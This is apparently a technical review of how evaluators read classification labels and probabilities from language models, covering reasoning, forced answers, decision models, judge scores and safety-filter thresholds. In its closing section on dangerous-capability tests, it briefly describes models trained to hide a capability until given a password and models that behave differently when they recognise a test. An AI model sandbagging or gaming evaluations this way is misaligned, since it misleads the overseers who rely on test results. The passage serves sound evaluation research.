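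Training improves the predictions considerably. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) appended redundant tokens to the question "what is two plus two?" and checked how the words of the expected reply ranked at the later positions. The correct tokens were among the 200 most probable before training and in the top ten after training with mask tokens. A rank of 200 is too low for writing text, but a classifier compares only a few label words, and these might still be in the right order.

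They trained Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with eight masks, which allows at most nine tokens per run. The model averaged 5.22 tokens per run on GSM8K but only 2.38 on MMLU. Each added mask helped less, and on MMLU the eighth added just 0.02. The later probabilities may still be accurate. If many different words could stand at position 8, even a perfect marginal would give each of them a low probability, and most guesses would fail. Those failures wouldn't affect a label score, which depends on the marginal being accurate.

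Several other designs train the model to predict the same quantity. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) inserts learnable tokens, each trained to predict a token some distance ahead. *MARS* (2026) replaces whole blocks of future text with masks and trains the model to fill them in. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes the alternative without extra input tokens, in which separate heads each predict one later token. In all three, the usual training loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability of the later token given only the text before the gap. This probability is the marginal for the training text rather than for the original model's own continuations.

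Text generators need an extra component because the most probable token at each position may not fit with its neighbours. Samragh and colleagues added a small network to choose tokens that go together. A classifier with single-token labels doesn't have this problem because it reads one position at a time, but a classifier with longer class names does. Qian and colleagues suggest that their method handles longer names naturally by adding up scores across positions, but they tested only single tokens. A high probability for "very" at one position and "positive" at the next doesn't show that the two occur together.

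### Early answers in diffusion models

Diffusion language models normally read later positions, because each pass predicts the positions that are still masked, as *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules* (2025) explains. Masks appear throughout the models' training, unlike an improvised placeholder.

*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trains a left-to-right model on text with everything after a certain point masked, and scores its predictions at all the masked positions. If the loss counts only the first masked position, this becomes ordinary next-token training. The loss terms for the other positions teach the model to predict later tokens while the text in between is still unknown. LLaMA2 had no such training with its unknown-word token.

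The model often reaches its final answer before the text is complete. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) tested LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B and found that up to 99% of instances could be decoded correctly with half the usual passes. Its method, Prophet, measures the gap between the two most probable tokens and fills in all the remaining tokens once the gap passes a threshold. This cut the number of passes by a factor of up to 3.4. *Just on Time* (2026) decides when to stop separately for each token, so a position can be final while its neighbours are still changing.

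For classification, an evaluator could reserve one masked position for the label, compare the label words there after each pass and stop when one is clearly more probable than the others. The 99% figure is a best case after half the passes, which is still many more than one, so it can't be used to estimate how accurate the first pass would be. The label collapse that Guo and Yuan found in diffusion models would also remain a problem.

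## Reading the answer after written reasoning

The placeholder method saves model runs by skipping the text between the prompt and the label. Evaluators can't skip that text with many current models, because these models write out their reasoning before they answer. The evaluator must read the label at the end, either by extracting it from the text or by comparing the probabilities of the label words at the start of the final answer.

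Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, used the second approach to detect unsafe text. They let the model finish its reasoning, appended the opening of a field named "classification", and compared the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at the next token. This is ordinary next-token scoring with the model's reasoning included in the prompt.

### One argument and a near-certain label

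If r is the reasoning, the score estimates P(c | x, r), the probability of label c given the input x and that particular reasoning. A majority vote over many samples instead estimates P(c | x), the probability averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written.

Suppose a model writes an argument about a sarcastic film review before labelling it, and the argument concludes "negative" 60% of the time and "positive" 40% of the time. After each argument, the model gives the matching label a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "negative" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. But after any single argument, the probability of "negative" is either 0.99 or 0.01, and neither value shows that the model often reaches the other label.

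A swap experiment in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) supports this account. The researchers took inputs on which the model gave its label a probability close to 1, and replaced the reasoning with an argument for the opposite label, written about a different input. The prediction switched, and the new label again had a probability extremely close to 1. The paper calls this probability "extraction confidence" because it measures how clearly the reasoning points to a label, not how likely the label is to be right.

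If reasoning moves the uncertainty from the label token into the choice of argument, agreement between several samples should become a better measure of confidence than the label token's probability. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this in models that answer questions about images. It compared the measures by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Token probability had the lowest error in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset without reasoning, while sample agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 with reasoning. Even the best measure can still be poor. On one difficult benchmark, reasoning lowered the error of Gemma 3 4B's sample agreement from 0.752 to 0.542, which is still far too large to treat the agreement rate as the probability that an answer is correct.

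*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether the answer it reached is correct. Low confidence at the start can therefore be followed by justified high confidence at the end, since the model may have worked out the answer in between. High final confidence is misleading when the model becomes equally certain of its wrong answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are generally overconfident, and that deeper reasoning makes this worse, especially on tasks where it doesn't improve accuracy.

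### Requested and forced answers

Losing a graded probability may be acceptable if reasoning makes the label more accurate. To measure that gain, an evaluator has to compare the reasoned answer with a direct one, which can be requested or forced. To request a direct answer, the evaluator only asks for it in the prompt, as in "Give only the final answer". To force one, the evaluator also prefills the start of the reply and cuts the reply off after a few tokens.

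Ariel and colleagues found that only four of 20 published comparisons constrained the direct answer in any way. In the other 16, the model was free to write its reasoning before answering. To see how much this matters, they tested 29 open-weight models from five families, with up to 35 billion parameters, in three conditions. The models reasoned step by step, were asked for a direct answer, or were forced to answer in at most 16 tokens after the opening of an answer box. Each condition used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

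The share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens, w, averaged 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. In a sample labeled by a language model, 63% of the long answers on GSM8K contained a reasoning step, compared with 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. At most 1% of the short answers contained a reasoning step.

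Long answers were also more accurate than forced answers to the same questions. On MATH-500, 38.0% of long answers were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of answers after step-by-step reasoning. When the requested answers were short, requested and forced answers had similar accuracy (24.3% and 27.9%). The requested answers therefore already included much of the benefit of reasoning, which made the measured gain smaller.

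The effect was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. An evaluator who saw only the 2.7-point gain might decide that reasoning isn't worth the extra tokens, even though 79% of the "direct" answers in that comparison were long. The table gives results on 100 questions per benchmark. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

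| Benchmark | Requested (%) | Forced (%) | Step by step (%) | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| HotpotQA | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Because w varies so much between models, the choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains from reasoning for each pair of the 29 models. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed which model gained more in 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Changing only the prompt template reversed 4% to 8% of pairs. Some reversals involved models with almost equal gains, but on MATH-500 the order also changed for 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains were more than 5 points apart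 under both baselines.

How the answer is obtained can change general conclusions about reasoning. Researchers have often reported that larger models gain more from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues tested this on eight model series, each with several sizes. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series with requested answers, but in only four with forced ones.

Requested answers also depend heavily on how the request is worded. When the prompt didn't mention working at all, w on GSM8K rose to 100%. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings.

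The right baseline depends on the purpose. Requested answers suit a team that will deploy a classifier by asking for just the label, since any spontaneous reasoning will also happen in deployment. Forced answers are better for finding out what written reasoning adds, but forcing can affect the answer in ways other than removing reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long requested answers to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, yet its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the evaluators prefilled the start of its reply. Prefilling usually lowers accuracy by removing reasoning, so this gain must have another cause, which Ariel and colleagues don't identify.

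### Correcting for spontaneous reasoning

Ariel and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the lengths of the requested answers. Let F be a model's forced accuracy, R its requested accuracy and C its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning. If short requested answers are as accurate as forced ones, and long ones are as accurate as reasoned ones, then

R = (1 − w) × F + w × C

Subtracting both sides from C gives

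C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F)

The gain over requested answers should therefore equal the gain over forced answers times the share of short answers. For Qwen4-Max on the 398 MATH-500 questions, this gives (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured gain of 2.7.

The next table shows how well the correction recovers the ranking of models. It counts the pairs of models that each measure ranks differently from the gain over requested answers.

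| Benchmark and scoring | Pairs | Reversed by the forced gain | Reversed by the corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, strict | 406 | 83 | 48 |
| MATH-500, strict | 406 | 84 | 24 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, strict | 378 | 68 | 70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, lenient | 378 | 85 | 47 |
| HotpotQA, lenient | 406 | 84 | 88 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction failed under strict scoring because short requested answers often left out the answer box and were marked wrong even when they were right. R was therefore low because of formatting rather than reasoning. Lenient scoring removed most of that problem. On HotpotQA, the correction failed because answers are often long names, and only 20% of the answers that ran past 16 tokens contained any reasoning. Reasoning also added little there, with a median gain of 0.7 points, so small errors were enough to reorder the models.

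The assumption behind the formula holds only roughly, even on mathematics. In the median model, long requested answers closed 47% of the gap between forced and reasoned accuracy on MATH-500. When they close only part of the gap, the correction removes too much and underestimates the gain.

The corrected gain can still be useful for choosing models. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can run step-by-step reasoning on only a third of its models and asks the rest for just the answer. On MATH-500, choosing that third by the gain over forced answers lost 13.2 points per chosen model compared with the best possible choice, while choosing by the corrected gain lost 0.8 points. For a classifier with short class names, w should be a better sign of reasoning than it was on HotpotQA, though the study didn't test sentiment or topic labels.

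### Fewer detections at a low false-alarm rate

These comparisons measure accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. A safety filter usually has to keep false alarms rare, because most of the messages it checks are harmless and each false alarm blocks a legitimate user. Chegini and colleagues therefore measured recall, the share of unsafe texts the filter catches, with the threshold set so that it flags at most 1% of safe texts.

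They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for this task and tested it with and without written reasoning. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the version with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 13.8%, while the version without reasoning caught 40.0%. For 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are unsafe, these rates would give:

| Classifier | Unsafe messages caught | Safe messages flagged |
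|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, threshold 0.5 | 769 | 15,147 |
| With reasoning, false alarms at 1% | 138 | 990 |
| Without reasoning, false alarms at 1% | 400 | 990 |

The cause is visible in the scores. After reasoning, most were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for misclassified texts. Without reasoning, many were between 0.3 and 0.7. To see how the scores become extreme, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after every token and read the label probabilities there. For one harmless message, the probability of the label "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average over all false alarms also rose steadily.

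Some safe texts score as high as the clearest unsafe ones, and rescaling the scores afterwards wouldn't fix this. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on how the scores rank the texts, and a temperature adjustment keeps that order.

Asking the model to write down its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 didn't solve the problem either. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, average recall at 1% false alarms was:

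| Score | Without reasoning (%) | After reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Confidence written as a number | 10.0 | 15.5 |

The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly overall, with an average correlation above 0.8. But a model tends to write only a few round numbers. If it writes "95" for 3% of the safe texts, no threshold can separate those texts from the unsafe ones that also got 95.

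Reasoning doesn't always reduce recall. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could detect answers that a source document doesn't support. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it when the threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at the 0.5 threshold, so the threshold needed little tightening to reach 1%.

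Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall on CovidQA to 79.2%, and on the other datasets it generally matched or beat the better mode. This is probably because the direct score breaks near-ties. If two texts both score 0.99 after reasoning, but 0.90 and 0.30 without it, their averages are 0.945 and 0.645, so the text that scores high in both modes ranks higher. Averaging takes little extra compute, since the direct score needs only one more run.

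### Decision models and *System1-Arena*

Several companies now offer decision models, which take an input, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single run, without writing any text. Examples are Jev from TypeSafe AI, Microsoft-Decision-1, the Decision-2.0 family and OpenAI's Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna.

*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared decision models with ordinary language models on 78,362 questions from 87 tasks, including text classification, retrieval, safety and forecasting. The decision models returned probabilities directly. For open-weight models, the researchers read the probabilities of the label tokens at the start of the answer and renormalised them. Reasoning can't be turned off in the gpt-oss models, so the researchers read those probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. Closed language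 models wrote a probability for each option as a number.

The study scored the probabilities with a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all options. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. A model that always gave its chosen option a probability of 1 would score about twice its error rate. The fifth column of the table gives this figure for comparison. The further a model's Brier score falls below this figure, the more its probabilities help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

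| Model | Source of the probabilities | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Brier score if always certain | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Written after reasoning | 81.1 | 0.232 | 0.378 | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Written without reasoning | 71.2 | 0.461 | 0.576 | $0.14 |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Decision model | 73.0 | 0.343 | 0.540 | 316 GPU-seconds |
| Jev 1.13 | Decision model | 72.6 | 0.349 | 0.548 | $0.05 |
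| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Decision model | 70.9 | 0.369 | 0.582 | $0.04 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | Decision model | 68.6 | 0.424 | 0.628 | $0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Label tokens, no reasoning | 73.9 | 0.474 | 0.522 | 142 GPU-seconds |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Label tokens, no reasoning | 70.2 | 0.391 | 0.596 | 142 GPU-seconds |
| gpt-oss-120b | Label tokens after reasoning | 71.8 | 0.534 | 0.564 | 101 GPU-seconds |

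The probabilities from gpt-oss-120b are barely better than assigning complete certainty to every chosen answer, as one would expect after reasoning. But skipping the reasoning doesn't guarantee useful probabilities, since Gemma-4-31B's are almost as bad without it. Gemma gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, though it was right on only about 74%.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly on four open-weight models. Each model wrote one piece of reasoning per question, up to 2,048 tokens long. They cut it at different lengths and read the label probabilities after each cut. At the full token limit, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. Its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy almost doubled, from 11.2 to 21.8 percentage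 points.

Stopping a model's reasoning early can leave it less accurate than not reasoning at all. DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell from 69.7% with no reasoning to 56.3% when its reasoning was stopped after 128 tokens. The models weren't told that their reasoning would be cut short, so this result shows the effect of an interruption. A model told to reason briefly might do better.

Decision-2.0-Vega-27B is a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B. It was 2.8 points more accurate than the original model answering without reasoning, and 2.6 points less accurate than the original answering with reasoning. Its Brier score of 0.343 was better than the original's in both cases. Further training for this kind of output can therefore provide about half of the accuracy gain from reasoning and also improve the probabilities, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that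 of the change of interface.

Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned first and still had the highest accuracy and the best Brier score, so reasoning doesn't have to ruin a model's probabilities. Opus wrote its probabilities as numbers, so it could finish an argument for one option and still give another option 20%. QwQ-32B's written confidence gave poor results, but that study used a different measure and a very different model. Rounding 0.93 to 0.95 hardly affects a Brier score, but it can make it impossible to set a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues don't report recall at low false-alarm rates, so Opus's Brier score doesn't show that it would be a good filter at those rates.

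Opus cost about 70 times as much as GPT-6 Luna and 200 times as much as Jev, and it took 2.3 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 for Jev. Its lead in accuracy over Decision-2.0-Vega-27B varied by task. Opus scored 79.7% in text classification, compared with 75.1% for Vega, and led by 12 points on questions about tables and other structured data and by 18 points in forecasting. Part of this lead probably comes from Opus being a stronger model in ways other than reasoning. GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% in text classification without reasoning.

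### Averaging a judge's scores

Language models often act as judges that grade another model's reply, for example from 1 to 9. The usual readout is greedy: it takes the most probable grade and discards the others. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with the mean of the distribution:

mean = Σ k × P(k), with the sum over all grades k

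Suppose a judge gives reply A a grade of 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and gives reply B a grade of 7 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding gives both replies a 7, but the mean grade is 7.4 for A and 6.2 for B, so A ranks higher by the mean.

Across four judge models and several ways of asking, the mean agreed with human preferences more often than the greedy grade in 92 of 120 cases. Written reasoning usually reduced the benefit. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B when it graded replies one at a time on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs with known preferences:

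| Readout | After reasoning (%) | Without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable grade | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Mean grade | 72.7 | 79.3 |

Reasoning narrowed the distribution, reducing its average standard deviation from 0.101 to 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. This left less information to use when taking the mean.

Most of the mean's advantage came from breaking ties. Without reasoning, Llama's greedy grades tied on 35% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The mean picked the right reply in 69% of those pairs. Scoring 0.69 instead of 0.50 on 35% of the pairs accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 percentage points gained. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3.7 of 4.0 points. An evaluator choosing only between "positive" and "negative" shouldn't expect a similar gain, because ties between two label probabilities are rare and the labels have no meaningful average. The method suits ordered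 classes, such as one to five stars.

Reasoning did help the smaller judges when they compared two replies in one prompt and named the better one. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with the mean was 74.2% after reasoning and 68.6% without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this comparison is harder for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the lost information. GPT-4o was more accurate without reasoning even on this task, at 90.5% compared with 88.6% after reasoning.

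These judges are old, but the basic result has held up. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James et al., 2026) found that scores computed from the full distribution usually beat greedy grades. It also combined the distributions of several judges, with weights that depended on the example. The combined scores agreed with the reference scores better than the strongest single judge did in 12 of 16 settings.

### Thresholds and single labels

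A classifier needs graded probabilities when its two kinds of mistake have different costs. If a false alarm costs a and a missed case costs b, the cheapest rule is to flag a text when its probability of being unsafe exceeds

a / (a + b)

When a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.95. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If they aren't, an evaluator can choose the threshold on labelled examples instead, but the scores must still rank the texts well near the threshold. A label extracted from text has no threshold to adjust, so the evaluator has to accept whatever false-alarm rate the model produces.

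The same need arises when a system sends its least certain cases to a person, or ranks thousands of articles for a reader who has time for fifty. Here, a direct label probability, a decision model or an average of direct and reasoned scores is a better starting point than one reading after reasoning. Sampling several arguments also makes the scores more graded, but only in coarse steps. With eight samples, the highest score is eight votes out of eight. If 2% of safe texts get that score, any vote threshold that flags unsafe texts will also flag at least 2% of safe ones, so it can't meet a 1% limit on false alarms.

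A single label is enough when every input must get one and all mistakes are about equally serious, as when a shop counts its favourable reviews or a benchmark reports accuracy. The evaluator can use whichever readout is most accurate, even if the model assigns 99% probability to every answer. Written reasoning is worth the extra computation if the model is more accurate on that task with it than when asked for just the label.

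## Choosing a readout and checking the score

The same test questions can support different claims, and each claim needs its own readout. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing or running a test. For a classifier, that means deciding whether the score should predict what users will get, show what the model can do at its best, or rank two models.

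### Matching the readout to the claim

| Claim | Readout | Prompt and settings | Reply without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users will get this accuracy | The one the product uses, including its parser | Copied from the product | Whatever the product does with it, usually an error |
| The model can do this task | The most accurate one that passes the checks below | Tuned for this model on separate items | A fault to find and repair |
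| Model A is better than model B | The same scoring rule for both, checked on each | Identical, or tuned with equal effort | The same treatment for both |

Comparing models is the hardest case. The International Network recommends always holding the scoring criteria and graders constant, but lets the prompt vary when the aim is to find each model's best performance. A model's score on a prompt that suits it badly is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. Verma similarly distinguishes between giving both models an identical prompt, which is a controlled comparison, and giving each its own chat template, which is closer to how people would use them.

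The evaluator has to run the checks below on each model separately, even if the scoring code is identical, because position 0 may contain the answer for one model and a preamble for the other.

Sometimes nobody knows yet how the model will be deployed. Ariel and colleagues also tested this case with their hypothetical team, which could use step-by-step reasoning for only a third of its models. When the team chose models based on 100 trial questions, dividing the questions equally between requested and forced answers limited the worst-case loss on GSM8K to 1.83 points per chosen model, compared with 2.78 for the better of the two undivided trials. Dividing the questions also did better on the other three benchmarks and required no extra model runs.

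### Four checks on a small sample

The International Network suggests starting with two to five items and gradually increasing the run size. A random sample of about 100 items is then enough to expose most serious faults. Verma also recommends reading some correct, some incorrect and some unparsed replies. That selection helps find faults, but only the random sample directly shows how often they occur.

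1. Find where the answer stands. Save the full replies, mark the position of the answer in twenty of them, and print the most probable tokens at the position that the program scores. Use the prompt exactly as the model receives it, with the chat template and any prefilled words. If the answer comes later than the scored position, move the readout, add a prefix or parse the text.
2. Add up the probability of the label words at that position. If they hold most of it, the ranking describes the answers that the model would actually write. If they hold very little, the ranking may still be right, but it needs support from the fourth check. An evaluator who gets only text from the model has to skip this step.
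3. Count truncated, unparsed and refused replies separately, because each needs a different repair. Then read some of the parsed replies and compare the extracted label with the model's answer. If 60 parsed replies contain no misreading, the true rate of misreadings could still be as high as about 5%.
4. Compare two readouts item by item. Record how often both are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, and neither is right.

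The four counts show disagreements that similar averages hide, as happened with Llama 2 7B. Suppose generated text is right on 70 of 100 items, next-token scoring on 68, and both on only 45. Then 25 items are right only in the text and 23 only at the next token. These 48 items are the ones to read first. At least one readout is right on 93 items, but the model shouldn't get credit for all of them, because choosing the better readout for each item requires the answer key.

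The result of this check applies only to the prompt tested. When Molfese and colleagues compared next-token scoring with their annotators' readings of the text, Cohen's kappa was 94.1 with a prompt that required a fixed answer format and 74.7 with the question alone. Two readouts can also agree because the same fault affects both, such as a prompt that cuts off the last option.

If the checks find nothing and the score is still surprisingly low, the software that runs the model may be at fault. A survey that Verma cites found that one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same weights, prompts and decoding. The International Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since a wrong chat template or heavy compression of the weights can make a model worse without producing an error message.

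Even with greedy decoding, a model's output can change with the software that runs it. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K problems with two implementations of attention, one of the model's main operations. The text differed on 55.1% of the problems, and accuracy was 90.2% with one implementation and 92.6% with the other. Repeated runs with the same implementation differed on less than 1% of the problems. The accuracy gap could be due to chance with only 256 problems, but an evaluator who changes the readout and the software together can't tell which one changed the score.

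### What to do with unparsed replies

Suppose a model answers 1,000 items, the extractor finds a label in 620 replies, and 527 of those labels are right. Accuracy is 52.7% if every unparsed reply counts as an error, and 85% on the parsed replies alone. With u as the share of the 380 unparsed replies that contain the right answer, the true accuracy is

A = 0.62 × 0.85 + 0.38 × u

| Unparsed replies that are right, u | Accuracy on all 1,000 items (%) |
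|---|---|
| 0% | 52.7 |
| 25% | 62.2 |
| 40% | 67.9 |
| 85% | 85.0 |
| 100% | 90.7 |

Based on the count alone, the true figure could be anywhere between 52.7% and 90.7%. This range assumes that the extractor read the 620 parsed replies correctly. If it mistook some wrong answers for right ones, the true figure could be below 52.7%.

The 85% figure holds for all the items only if 323 of the 380 unparsed replies are also right. Labels often go missing for reasons related to a question's difficulty, not at random, so that accuracy can't be assumed. Ariel and colleagues scored each question's difficulty for a model by the percentage of other models whose forced answers to it were wrong. Each 10-point increase in difficulty raised the odds of a long requested answer by about 11% on both mathematics benchmarks. A token limit cuts off long answers, so the complete replies tend to come from easier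 questions.

The results of Molfese and colleagues, described earlier, also support this. When the prompt contained only the question, their search patterns gave an accuracy of 57.8% if every unparsed reply counted as wrong and 63.3% if every one counted as right. Accuracy on the parsed replies alone was 61.2%, and the fine-tuned extractor gave 59.7% overall. If the extractor changed only the unparsed replies, about a third of those were right, compared with 61% of the parsed ones. This estimate is rough because the extractor also reread the parsed replies.

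The bias can also go the other way. A model may write its most careful arguments in a form that the extractor can't read, so the unparsed replies are better than the parsed ones. The evaluator can check this by reading some of them. If 50 of the 380 unparsed replies are drawn at random and 20 contain the right answer, the estimate for u is 40% and the estimate for all 1,000 items is 67.9%. The standard error of the overall estimate is about 2.5 points, so an hour or two of reading narrows a range of 38 points to about 10. Truncated replies need another run with a higher limit, because the text may not contain an answer.

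For a product that discards unparsed replies, 52.7% is the actual accuracy. The 85% figure is useful if the product sends unparsed replies to a person, because it covers only the labels the product assigns by itself.

### Inflation from choosing the best readout

Repairing a readout usually means trying several, and reporting the one with the highest test score overstates its accuracy. Suppose ten readouts all have a true accuracy of 50% and the evaluator tests them on 200 items, so that each measured score has a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best readout will score about 55.4% on average, but its expected score on new items is still 50%.

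In practice the errors are correlated, because the readouts use the same model and the same items. A sample that happens to contain easy questions raises all ten scores together, without favoring any of them. If the correlation between any two readouts' results on an item is ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. At 50% accuracy, a correlation of 0.8 means that two readouts are both right or both wrong on 90% of the items.

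| Readouts tried | Inflation, independent errors (points) | Inflation, correlation of 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 4.0 |

A hundred attempts is realistic, since five prompts, five label pairs and four bias corrections already make 100 combinations. Inflation is smaller when one readout is far better than the rest, because it is then chosen for its accuracy rather than by chance.

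The remedy is to choose the readout on one set of items and report its score on another. The International Network calls failing to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests 70–80% of the items for tuning, 20–30% for the final score, and a handful for exploration.

With only 200 items, that division leaves 40 to 60 for the final score, and the standard error of 6 to 8 points is larger than the inflation the division removes. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of items usually matters more. For a small test, an evaluator can choose the readout on one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Every item then counts towards the result, and no item is scored with a readout that was chosen using that item.

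Splitting by items doesn't protect against choosing a readout that works with only one prompt, so Ariel and colleagues also tested their choices on a separate set of prompt templates. Evaluators can also avoid most of the problem by choosing the readout from parse rates, label probabilities and hand-read answers, which don't require the answer key. Recording that choice before the main run makes it credible to others. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations.

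### Low scores as evidence of safety

Developers and governments use tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, to decide which precautions a model needs. In these tests, a readout that misses answers makes the model look safer than it is. On the cybersecurity questions described earlier, reading generated text instead of token probabilities lowered Gemma 4's score by about 41 points.

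How much a low score should reassure anyone depends on how likely a capable model would have been to get the same score:

odds after the test = odds before × P(low score | capable) / P(low score | not capable)

Suppose there is a 50% chance before the test that the model is capable, and a model without the capability always scores low. If a capable model would score low only 5% of the time, a low score reduces that chance to about 5%. If refusals and parsing failures would give a capable model a low score half the time, a low score reduces it only to about 33%.

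The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists practices that include detecting and fixing "egregious failures" and testing different prompts, tools and written reasoning. According to the Institute, research has found that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Much of that improvement comes from tools and agent software, so a better way of reading multiple-choice letters is unlikely to help as much, but a faulty readout can hide the gains from all the other methods.

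An evaluator can test the readout with easy, harmless control questions in the same format as the dangerous ones, with the same options, token limit and extractor. If the model fails the control questions, the measurement is broken. Some controls should be harmless questions from the same field, such as ordinary biology for a test about biological weapons, because refusals depend on the subject and a model that answers easy arithmetic may still refuse questions about biology.

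A model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, and a user may find a wording that gets it. The International Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, justify the choice, and document any attempts to bypass them. A low score with safeguards on can support a claim about the protected product but gives little support to one about the underlying model. The underlying model matters most when the weights are public or someone might steal them.

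The evaluator also has to make the more cautious assumption about unparsed replies. Suppose the 1,000 items above tested a dangerous capability and the level of concern was 70%. A reported score of 52.7% would not yet show that the model is below that level, because the upper limit is 90.7%. Even after the evaluator has read 50 unparsed replies, the plausible range for these items runs from about 63% to 73%, which still includes 70%.

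Some failures would pass all four checks. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tests elicitation methods on models trained to hide a capability until they receive a password. Such a model could write a clear, complete and wrong answer to every question, and no extractor would detect a problem. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the International Network warns that a model may recognise one without mentioning it in its output.

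Training the model further on the task is a stronger test, but it doesn't reliably show the upper limit of its ability either. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that training on human demonstrations can fail because the model might do better with strategies unlike those people use, or because the training might need too many examples.

More elicitation does not always make a score more accurate. A tuned prompt can overfit the test, and if an extractor answers the questions itself, the score can overstate the model's knowledge. The AI Security Institute also relates elicitation to the skills, expertise and computing resources of different malicious actors. Someone who has the weights can use a readout that needs every token probability, but a customer who receives only text cannot. Even a sound multiple-choice score measures only knowledge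 of the answers, which is not enough to carry out an attack.

A defensible conclusion therefore states the safeguards, the amount of elicitation and the readout used, and gives an upper limit on the share of questions the model answered correctly under those conditions. Whether that share is low enough is a separate judgement. The International Network's guidance explicitly excludes the interpretation of results.

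### What a report must state

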